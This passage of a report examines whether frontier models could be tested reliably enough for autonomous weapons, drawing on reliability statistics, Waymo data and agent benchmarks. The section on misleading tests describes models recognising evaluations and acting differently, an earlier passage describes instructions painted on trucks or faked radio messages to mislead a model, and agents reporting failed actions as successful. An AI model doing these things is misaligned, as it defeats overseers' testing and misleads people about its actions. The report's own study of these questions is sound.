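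*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), another recent proposal, treats a prompt as a list of requirements and determines which of them a set of tests checks. It measures how improbable each test is under a language model, then directs the model's attention to one requirement and measures again. A test counts as covering that requirement if it becomes no less probable. For the drone, this might reveal that no test checks the rule against firing near hospitals. But the method cannot find a requirement that nobody wrote down, and it counts the hospital rule as covered after one test, even if the model will encounter hospitals in many different forms.

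*AgentAssay* (2026) combines five kinds of test coverage for agents into one score. They include the share of the agent's tools that testers have tried and the share of the intended language models they have tried it with. The score is the geometric mean of the five shares (the fifth root of their product), so a zero in any of them makes the score zero. This is sensible, since an agent that works with one model may fail with another. But an agent with 100% on four of them and 10% on the fifth still scores 63%.

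None of these measures includes the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. A tester could reach 100% coverage by any of them and still miss half of what happens in use. The coverage that the bounds require is therefore undefined for language inputs until someone decides how to group the inputs and how often each group occurs.

Testers of a weapon have one advantage over testers of a chatbot: they can group situations by physical conditions, such as the type of vehicle, the weather and the distance to the nearest house, instead of by the text the model receives. The list of groups would still be incomplete, and testers would have to vary the wording of orders and reports within each group, but military experts could at least debate whether the list was reasonable.

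### Many steps and many copies

An attack by an agent is a series of decisions. The model might have to read its orders, plan a route, interpret several images, check for civilians and choose a moment to fire. If there are 20 steps and the model performs each correctly 99% of the time, its chance of performing all of them correctly is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. Nearly one mission in five would therefore contain a mistake, despite the high score on each step.

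This assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them makes the mission fail. Some mistakes would not affect the outcome, and an agent can correct others if it notices them. But an early mistake can also cause later ones, as when a model wrongly classifies a convoy as hostile and then interprets everything it sees on that assumption. Testers can avoid these complications by testing whole missions. To rule out a mission failure rate of 1%, 299 missions without a failure are enough, however the steps influence one another. If they tested only the individual steps, they would have to show a failure rate of about 0.05% for each, which takes roughly 6,000 trials of each step without a failure.

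Even a low failure rate makes a failure likely over enough uses. A drone that fails in 0.1% of attacks has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attacks.

Drones that run the same model may all fail at once. Suppose that 100 drones run copies of one model and that each has a 1% chance of misidentifying its target. On average, one drone will be wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more are wrong at once is less than one in a million. But if the drones all fail on the same inputs and are all looking at the same convoy, there is a 99% chance that none is wrong and a 1% chance that all 100 are. The average is the same in both cases, but an army might survive one mistaken missile much more easily than a hundred.

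Copies of a language model judging the same convoy would probably make partly correlated errors. They will not always agree, because their answers include some randomness and they may see the convoy from different angles. But they have the same training, so a disguise that fools one is likely to fool many. For the same reason, running 100 copies on one scene does not give testers 100 independent trials.

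A common engineering remedy is to install several different systems and let them vote. Butler and Finelli examined how much this helps in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, and they run every second for an hour. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together during the hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance of a system failure could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Almost all the apparent safety comes from assuming independence, and confirming that assumption directly would take as long as testing the whole system.

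There is evidence that even programs written by separate teams don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that compared 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard and that the next program may fail too. For example, a convoy at dusk with its markings covered is hard for any model. Replacing some of the copies with another company's model might help, but multiplying the two models' failure rates would not give a reliable estimate of how often both fail.

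### How long the tests would take

Butler and Finelli, who studied flight-control computers at NASA, considered a system that must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers would have to run a single copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to observe even one failure.

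Fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because programmers find the most frequent ones first and the rest can take too long to appear. The two researchers took data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six faults. They extended the trend and calculated that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but that the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

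These results concern extreme reliability, which weapons may not need. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because a simpler and safer system may offer less protection against the enemy. They also point to robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If trained soldiers misidentify one target in a hundred, a drone that misidentifies one in a thousand might be an improvement, and testers can establish that rate with a few thousand trials without an error.

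Testing is also easier when a system makes decisions infrequently. A flight computer may process ten inputs every second, whereas a drone may choose a target once a day. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs only about 16 months of testing to meet their strict standard. They warned that few real systems can be tested that fast, because systems with infrequent inputs usually have long computations to do and testers must also check each answer. A frontier model would take longer than a tenth of a second to work through an attack. Even so, making the trials resemble war may be much harder than running enough of them.

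#### Self-driving cars

The best-known application of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so even a dangerous car could drive for years without killing anyone. The figures below all use a 95% confidence level.

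| What the test drive should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is no higher than for human drivers | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's failure rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The car's rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

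The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of 3/n. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars and would need other kinds of evidence and limited pilot schemes.

Ten years later, one company has driven almost that far. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo's detailed data to the end of March, when the total was 220.6 million miles, imply about three of these more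 severe crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance records over 25.3 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers.

Waymo's record does not refute the RAND report. Fewer miles were needed to detect a difference because the cars turned out to be much more than 20% safer than human drivers, and because Waymo counts serious injuries together with deaths, which gives it more events to compare. The record is strong evidence about the cars now on the road, but most of the miles came after Waymo had begun carrying passengers, so the company could not have had this evidence when it first removed the driver.

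The separate cities show how little a clean record can mean. In three of them Waymo had no crash with a serious injury or death by the end of March, which its tables present as a reduction of 100%. The zero-failure bound gives a more useful picture:

| City | Driverless miles | Highest rate compatible with no such crashes, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.06 | 0.15 |
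| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.56 | 0.23 |

In Los Angeles, the record alone shows that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) included results for Atlanta for the first time. Human drivers would have had only about one such crash over the same distance there, so the Atlanta data alone can't rule out that the cars are twice as dangerous as people. It is much more likely that they drive about as well there as they do elsewhere, but that conclusion assumes the cities are similar.

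The data also cover a limited range of conditions. Waymo says that its cities had no appreciable snow and that its comparison with human drivers excludes motorways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The 270 million miles therefore give no direct bound on the failure rate on a snowy mountain road. Quartz also reports that critics want more evaluations by people independent of Waymo.

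A developer of autonomous weapons would have much less evidence to work with than a developer of self-driving taxis. A taxi produces useful data every minute, mostly without hurting anyone, and a crash leaves witnesses, an insurance claim and often a police report. Companies can start in an easy district with a human behind the wheel and expand as the results come in. Pedestrians may be unpredictable, but few of them study the car to make it crash, as an enemy would study a weapon to make it fail. A weapon would gather real experience only in war, where mistakes kill people and, as with the trucks on the road, it may be impossible to establish afterwards who was right.

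### Evidence other than test results

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* criticises the RAND calculation for judging a driverless car only by the miles it has driven. The contributor argues that any company building such a car would take many precautions, which give it some confidence before test driving begins, and would rather ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Even so, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

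#### Prior knowledge

Engineers trust a new bridge partly because they have built similar bridges. Such prior knowledge has to be strong to make much difference. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who can test a system for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure, must begin the test already practically believing that it will.

That belief might come from the developer's success with earlier models. If an observer starts with no opinion about how often a company's methods succeed, and then sees n successes in n attempts, a standard formula puts the probability that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good models in a row, this is 90%. The formula assumes that the new model is similar to the earlier ones, but Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. It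 would be optimistic to treat a model's success at repairing software as evidence of how reliably it would attack trucks.

#### Simulation

Faster computers have made it easier to run large numbers of tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their work and wrote that testers can now simulate very extensive tests. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator is accurate and whether the procedure for judging the answers is right.

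Extra runs in a simulator do not reduce doubt about whether the simulator is accurate. If there is one chance in 20 that it misrepresents something important, such as how launchers look through smoke, that chance is still one in 20 after a million runs without a failure. The doubt has the same effect as an untested situation with a weight of 5%. Testers can reduce it only by comparing the simulator with real events.

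#### Formal proofs

For some programs, engineers can prove mathematically that a certain kind of failure will never happen, which no number of tests can do. A proof requires an exact statement of what the program should do and a design that makes the proof manageable. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. No one designed frontier models that way, and no one has the exact definition of "military truck" that a proof would need.

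Engineers could instead prove that a small conventional program between the model and the weapon will, for example, block every shot outside an agreed area or after a certain hour. The program would limit where or when a mistake can happen, but it wouldn't make the model better at telling tankers from launchers. The guarantee also depends on facts outside the proof, such as whether the drone can determine its position when the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. As Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

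Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that the most critical tasks require no more than about one failure in 100 million hours, which AI components cannot currently achieve. That standard may be far stricter than a weapon needs, but this shortfall suggests that designers who want extreme reliability will have to get it from the parts around the model.

#### Safety cases

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in one written argument. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes Waymo's version as a formal explanation of how a company determines that a car is safe enough to drive without a human driver, with the evidence for that conclusion. The top-level claim is that the risk is acceptable, and it rests on narrower claims that each have their own support.

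Waymo's evidence includes an analysis of possible hazards, simulated collisions that compare the car with an attentive human driver, predicted crash rates, and monitoring after release. It can also introduce new software gradually and limit how far the cars drive with it, so that an unexpected fault does less damage. Each method can compensate for some weaknesses of the others. For example, Waymo can simulate dangerous situations that rarely occur on the road, then use data from real driving to check whether the simulations were realistic.

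A safety case is only as good as its list of hazards, because it can look complete even when a hazard is missing. Littlewood and Strigini found that people usually combine evidence informally and often unconvincingly, and that when it is combined rigorously, the total is stronger than any single piece, but not dramatically. Two pieces of evidence may also share a flaw. For example, if the testers built a simulator from the same recordings they used to check it, its agreement with those recordings adds little evidence.

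Following a recognised procedure does not establish how reliable a system is either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers still did not agree on what reliability they could claim for a system on the basis that its makers had followed the standard.

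A safety case for the drone above the trucks would have to include the share of attacks the tests represent, the evidence that the simulator resembles the battlefield, and the most an enemy could change the conditions. Readers could then dispute each of these separately. Where the evidence is insufficient, Littlewood and Strigini see three options: keep the system out of use, deploy it with only limited confidence that it meets its safety requirements, or set less strict requirements, at least at first. They write that the last would rightly be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, rather than one based on overstated technical evidence.

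## Why results on other tasks may not carry over to weapons

Developers have many test results for frontier models, mostly from programming, office work, science and mathematics. The lack of weapons tests would matter much less if good results on these tasks predicted good results in attacking targets. Several dozen people who work for Anthropic's competitors have told the California court that current models are not fit to attack targets.

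### The briefs by OpenAI and Google employees

On March 9, 2026, a few hours after Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of people outside the case. More than 30 people signed, all in a personal capacity, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* put the number at 37, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

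The signatories acknowledge that someone could connect a frontier model to a weapon. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic*, they compare this to a child's tricycle, which can physically travel on an interstate highway although nobody allows it. On technical grounds, they argue that models are unreliable in conditions unlike their training, cannot weigh harm to bystanders in context as people do, hallucinate, and reason in ways that operators cannot inspect. They add that nobody can undo a lethal mistake.

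In a further brief filed in June, OpenAI and Google employees warned the court of several risks from lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight (Briseño, 2026, *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*). *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026), from a US policy group, lists similar weaknesses and points out that they are most dangerous where autonomy is most useful. Once jamming has cut the link to a drone's operator, nobody can step in if the model misreads an unfamiliar scene.

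All this is the expert opinion of the signatories, who work at companies that train frontier models and had no obvious commercial reason to help a competitor. But a court or an army cannot tell from it how large any of the four problems is, and the available measurements come mostly from civilian work.

### Conditions unlike the training

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the training examples. It does not directly determine how the model will respond to inputs unlike those examples. The model handles such inputs by extending the patterns it has learned, which often works very well. But if most missile launchers in its training images stood in deserts, the model may have partly learned to recognise deserts, and nobody would notice until it was given an image of a launcher in a forest.

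Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested how far success in one kind of office work extends to its neighbours. They built 507 tasks in five areas of business, such as changing an order, altering a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. In each task, the model had to talk to a simulated customer, follow the company's written policy and change the right records. A program then checked the final state of the records, so a polite reply earned nothing if the model had refunded the wrong person. Each model attempted each task 20 times. These are the average success rates of four of them:

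| Model | Retail | Travel booking | Car insurance | All five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.6% | 21.1% | 8.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7% | 50.0% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 68.1% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 55.9% | 46.6% | 58.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was one of Anthropic's two newest models when the company sued. It succeeded about two times in three on retail tasks but one time in 12 on car insurance tasks, which needed hardly more steps. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because models are more familiar with standard shop procedures, though the insurance policy document was also more than twice as long. The retail score was a poor guide to insurance, even though both are clerical work on a database and are much more like each other than either is like attacking trucks from a drone.

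In the same experiment, further training in the simulated offices raised the average success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small Chinese model, from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's. A developer can therefore make up for some of a model's unfamiliarity with a task by training it on the intended use. For weapons, this would require the same battlefield recordings and simulators as testing.

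#### Rewording and ambiguous orders

Even a small departure from familiar conditions, such as a change in wording, can change the result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, customer service and general web research. They had another model rewrite each instruction in five ways with the same meaning, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription", and compared the success rates. They also made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

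Most models handled the broken tools and altered formats well. Sensitivity to rewording varied much more between models, and the newest ones in the study, from the first half of 2026, had improved only modestly. A model can recover from a failed connection and still make a mistake when a word is replaced with a synonym. Two sentences that a person would usually recognize as equivalent are different inputs to the model and may lead it to different plans.

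Armies could reduce this problem by using fixed formats for orders, as they already do for some radio messages. They could not standardise intercepted conversations, and some orders are vague because the commander does not know what the drone will find. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on instructions with something missing or unclear. When a constraint on the task was ambiguous, one of OpenAI's Sol models completed 49% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 25.5% in all three. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, also completed 49% at least once, and 31.3% in all three. Success on every attempt matters more for an order such as "stay clear of the village", because a single failure could harm the villagers.

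#### Deceptive inputs

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks by an opponent, who would make inputs abnormal on purpose. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even when a person sees no difference. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which changes push its answer furthest towards the wrong label. An attacker without a copy can work out the changes on a similar network, because changes that fool one network often fool another.

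An attacker on a battlefield cannot edit the drone's video, but it can paint a pattern on the roof of a truck to mislead the model. The pattern is harder to design because it has to work from many angles and distances and through dust. If the model reads text, people can also put instructions where it will read them. A sign on the truck might say that headquarters has cancelled the strike, or a faked radio message might say that a bus is full of conscripts. Developers train models to treat such text as information about the scene and to take orders only from authorised people, but the same network processes both the text and the orders, so the model may still confuse them.

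How often an attack succeeds depends on how hard the attacker tries, so a developer cannot quote a single error rate for attacks. The useful measure would be how long a skilled team with known resources took to fool the drone.

#### Robots and drones

Most of the tasks in these studies take place entirely on computers. A drone has to judge a moving scene from noisy images, and the scene keeps changing while it processes them. Sifakis, a computer scientist who works on dependable system design, argues that today's agents have low reliability in the digital world and fail when they face the unpredictability of the physical world. This is his assessment, and he doesn't report trials of language models in robots or drones.

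Waymo's taxis crash much less than human drivers do, which is evidence that developers can make AI dependable in a physical task. But Waymo built and tested its system for driving, rather than connecting a general-purpose model to a steering wheel. Its success is only weak evidence that a model would be dependable with weapons if it has only done well at other tasks.

### Weighing harm to civilians

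The brief's second claim is about judgment. Even a drone that identifies every vehicle correctly must decide whether destroying a launcher is worth the danger to a family in the next car. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they do not understand subtle cues. A man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or seeking help, and a soldier who has been frightened himself might be able to tell which from how the man holds his hands.

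Sifakis distinguishes two kinds of goal. A transient goal is achieved once, such as reaching a destination. An invariant goal must hold all the time, such as never hitting anything. A self-driving car pursues both, and engineers can at least write them down. The rule against excessive civilian harm is harder to express as either kind, because the amount of harm it permits depends on the military value of the target. Combining the goal "destroy launchers" with "never harm a civilian" would forbid some lawful attacks. Replacing the second goal with a fixed limit, such as three civilians harmed, would still permit some unlawful ones.

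Unlike older autonomous weapons, a frontier model can discuss at length whether an attack is proportionate and refer to the law of armed conflict. The signatories may therefore be too pessimistic if they mean that models have no grasp of context. But a model's ability to write well about proportionality is only weak evidence that it would make good decisions under pressure.

The closest civilian tests measure whether an agent holds back when it should. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents analytical work in several stages and scores whether they go ahead, divert to another course or stop when they should. On the tasks where an agent should have diverted, 11 of 13 agents never made every decision correctly in all three attempts, and the best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on 11% of the tasks. On the tasks where it should have stopped, GPT-6 Astra was consistent, and every task it got right at least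 once it got right all three times. Deciding whether a data analysis is still sound is not the same as deciding whether to kill someone. Still, an agent that continues with a plan after the facts have changed would be dangerous if, for example, a school bus joined a convoy it was about to strike.

"As people do" also implies a comparison, which the brief's authors could support only by testing soldiers on the same cases.

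### Hallucination and calibration

Models often produce false statements because their training rewards guessing. Suppose a training exercise gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, that threshold is 50%. By the same formula, if an army considers a wrongful attack 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, a drone should fire only when the chance that the attack is correct is above 99%.

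Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which uses the one-point penalty. It asks factual questions from many professional fields and allows models to decline. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting a model's index from its accuracy gives the percentage it got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* showed GPT-5.5 with the best accuracy in April 2026, at 57%. By the autumn, according to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68%. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) collected the index scores in May.

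| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (spring) | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (spring) | 47% | 21% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn) | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable 5.1 knew far more than Opus 4.7 but gave false answers about as often, because it declined to answer fewer questions. Its developer could have used the extra knowledge to reduce mistakes, but in effect most of the gain went into answering more questions. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, did better on this measure. It had an index of 54 and an accuracy of at most 66%, so it was wrong on at most 12% of the questions. Some models have therefore come to make fewer false statements within a few months, but greater knowledge does not guarantee this improvement.

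Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that language models are too inaccurate for any targeting, and that the debate about Anthropic's restrictions distracts from this. She writes that generative AI often has an accuracy of about 50%. That fairly described some results on the AA-Omniscience benchmark in the spring, but it is now out of date for the best models. Accuracy also depends so much on the questions that no single percentage describes a model. Targeting from a drone raises a different kind of question, such as what is under a particular tarpaulin tonight, which a model can't answer from stored knowledge.

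#### Whether the model knows when it is wrong

A rule such as "fire only when more than 99% sure" relies on the model's confidence being a good guide to whether it is correct. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Even a calibrated model's confidence may not distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes. A drone that reports 80% confidence for every vehicle and identifies 80% of them correctly is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which vehicles to spare.

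The drone also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to its correct judgments than to its mistakes. Researchers measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgment has higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

Rabanser and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence after every task. Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its actual success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates a model's successes from its failures, had generally improved in customer service but not in web research, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. So a newer model's confidence might be more accurate on average but no better at identifying its errors.

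The models in this study rated their confidence after finishing the task, when they had seen whether their tools worked, but a drone must rate its confidence before it fires. Confidence that is well calibrated on ordinary trucks may also be poorly calibrated on disguised ones, so the drone could be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar scene.

### Different answers to the same prompt

Claude's answers to the same prompt vary, as Anthropic told the court, because the model samples them. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model is naming a vehicle and gives "launcher" 90% and "tanker" 10%, it will write "tanker" about one time in ten. The chosen text becomes part of the input for the next step, so a chance choice early in a chain of reasoning can change the conclusion.

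Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "launcher" becomes

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.988

and as the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the likeliest word. This makes the drone more consistent without making it more accurate. If the vehicle is really a tanker, the drone will now be wrong every time.

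Even at a temperature of zero, a model's results can vary from run to run. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it and still found this variation. A computer on board a drone could avoid the rounding problem by always calculating in the same order, though this would slow it somewhat. Even then, the drone's camera would never capture exactly the same scene twice, and tiny differences between images can also change the results unpredictably.

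#### Average success and success every time

To measure consistency separately from accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency was low in all 15 models, and the newest had not reliably improved on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task.

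An army would care more about how many tasks a model completes on every attempt than about its average success rate. In the business tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, but in all 20 on only 17.6% of the tasks.

If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, and each attempt independent, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row, since 0.665^20 is about 0.03%. But it never failed on a little under half of the tasks and succeeded about 36% of the time on the rest, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. This helps testers who can identify the hard tasks in advance and keep the model away from them. Even so, by the rule for clean records, a model that succeeds on all 20 attempts at a task could still have a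 failure rate of almost 14% on that task.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports much more favourable results. It ran 19 models five times each on 467 tasks that required long sequences of requests to other software. The frontier models' rates of success in all five runs were only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rates, and the highest five-run rate was 86.1%. The gap for GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, was 26.3 points.

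Part of the difference is that succeeding 20 times is harder than succeeding five times. Some of the inconsistency in the business tasks may also have come from the simulated customer, whose replies could vary. A real battlefield would be more like the business tasks, but the other side would be less cooperative. The two studies suggest that frontier models can be very consistent in orderly conditions and are less consistent when someone else affects the conversation.

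A stable average score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a November test of programming in unfamiliar software, found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable total score of any model, varying by no more than 0.4 points between full runs. It was also the least consistent model on individual tasks, but its higher and lower results cancelled out over the whole test. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. However, Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. An engineer who can check several attempts and keep the best might therefore prefer Opus 5.5, while someone who gets only one attempt, as when a drone fires a missile, would prefer GPT-6 Astra.

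### Reasoning that operators cannot inspect

An engineer can find out why an ordinary program fired a weapon by reading its code and finding the instruction responsible, but even a language model's developers cannot reliably tell why it made a decision. The decision comes from billions of numerical operations, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "trucks with long tubes are launchers". In the Anthropic case, the government called such systems "black box" models, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded the government's concession that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other such model.

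Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is often helpful. It may show, for example, that the model mistook a shadow for a gun barrel. But the text is another output of the same network, and it can omit what influenced the answer or give a plausible reason that played no part. An officer reviewing a strike could not be sure that the written explanation was the true one.

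The opacity of frontier models is a problem for reliability because it removes one of the ways to predict how they will behave in situations nobody has tested. People are opaque too, and nobody requires pilots to have their brains scanned, but someone who knows how soldiers think can guess how they will react to a surprise. With a frontier model, testers have to rely much more on watching what it does.

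Because language models are opaque, it is also hard to confirm that a fault has been fixed. When a conventional program confuses tankers with launchers, a programmer can correct the faulty rule and check what else depends on it. The developer of a language model can train it on more pictures of tankers, but must then test it again to see whether it learned the difference or only memorised the pictures.

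### Which failures shrink as models improve

A pessimistic forecast about models made in March could easily have been wrong by August. In car insurance, Claude's success rate rose from 8% with Opus 4.6 to 66% with Opus 5. Models also do many things that no developer tested them for individually, which the claim that they can only repeat their training can't explain. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model turned known software vulnerabilities into working attacks in every case on one benchmark, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor. Rapid progress on weapons tasks is therefore quite possible, including on tasks that look hopeless today.

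Several kinds of failure become less common as models become more capable. Models know more facts, complete more long tasks, and recover from more technical faults. Rabanser and colleagues found that in customer service, the newest models were much less likely to break rules, for example by changing a booking without permission. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. Serious violations were rare, but with a weapon even rare ones matter. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier agents behave about as consistently on hard tasks as on easy ones, so difficulty alone need not make them erratic.

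Greater capability has not reliably made models more consistent from run to run or better at distinguishing their mistakes from their successes, and it has only modestly reduced their sensitivity to wording. In the business tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.4 in four of the five areas. Of its failures, 97% involved problems with tools, such as not recovering from a failed lookup. Across all the models, some agents carried on after a tool error as if the action had worked. A drone that did this might report a launcher destroyed after its missile had missed.

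Results on other tasks are least certain to carry over to weapons when an enemy is trying to deceive the model. A better model may recognize disguises that fool today's models, but the enemy will have better models too and can use them to design new disguises. Nobody is trying to make the model fail on civilian tasks, so measurements on those tasks cannot show which side will gain more.

### When the tests themselves mislead

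Most of this evidence assumes that test results describe the model accurately, but they might not, for several reasons. One is that a benchmark's answer key may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one popular benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The models looked better calibrated on the reduced set because the faulty answers had made justified confidence look like overconfidence.

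A model's training data may also include the test material. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra's results on old software vulnerabilities reflected prior exposure to them, so it built a new test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Weapons testers would have the same problem if they used famous battles or published videos of air strikes.

A single run can mislead because its result depends partly on luck. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one of Anthropic's Sonnet models attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time, so a lucky run could have counted as solved up to 12 tasks that the model did not pass reliably. Results changed between runs on 25% of the tasks in that series, but on 46% in a second series that used 50 of the same tasks and the same settings.

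A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. Such signs can include a remark in the model's written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. Models learn from text that includes material about AI testing, and test scenarios tend to have recognisable features, such as tidy files, invented names and a conveniently timed dilemma.

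A model may recognise a test without acting differently in it. Researchers can check by running the same scenario with and without the features that reveal it is a test, then comparing the results. If the behaviour changes, the test does not measure the failure rate in use, however many trials the testers run.

Tests could understate or overstate the danger. A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than it would be in war, which would make it look too safe. But it may also fire more readily in a simulator because it concludes that the people on the screen are not real. The test would then exaggerate the danger, unless the model also mistook real people for simulated ones in war.

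Testers could make simulations harder to recognise by using real sensor recordings and mixing unannounced tests into routine work. They cannot make a test of the final decision to fire indistinguishable from a real attack, because the model would then have to conclude that it was about to kill someone.

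## What experiments with language models in war decisions found

Nobody publishes tests of language models on real air strikes, so the public evidence comes from simulated wars. These experiments are closer to the use Anthropic restricts than tests on hotel bookings are, although most of the models in them only read and write text.

### Strikes on civilian targets

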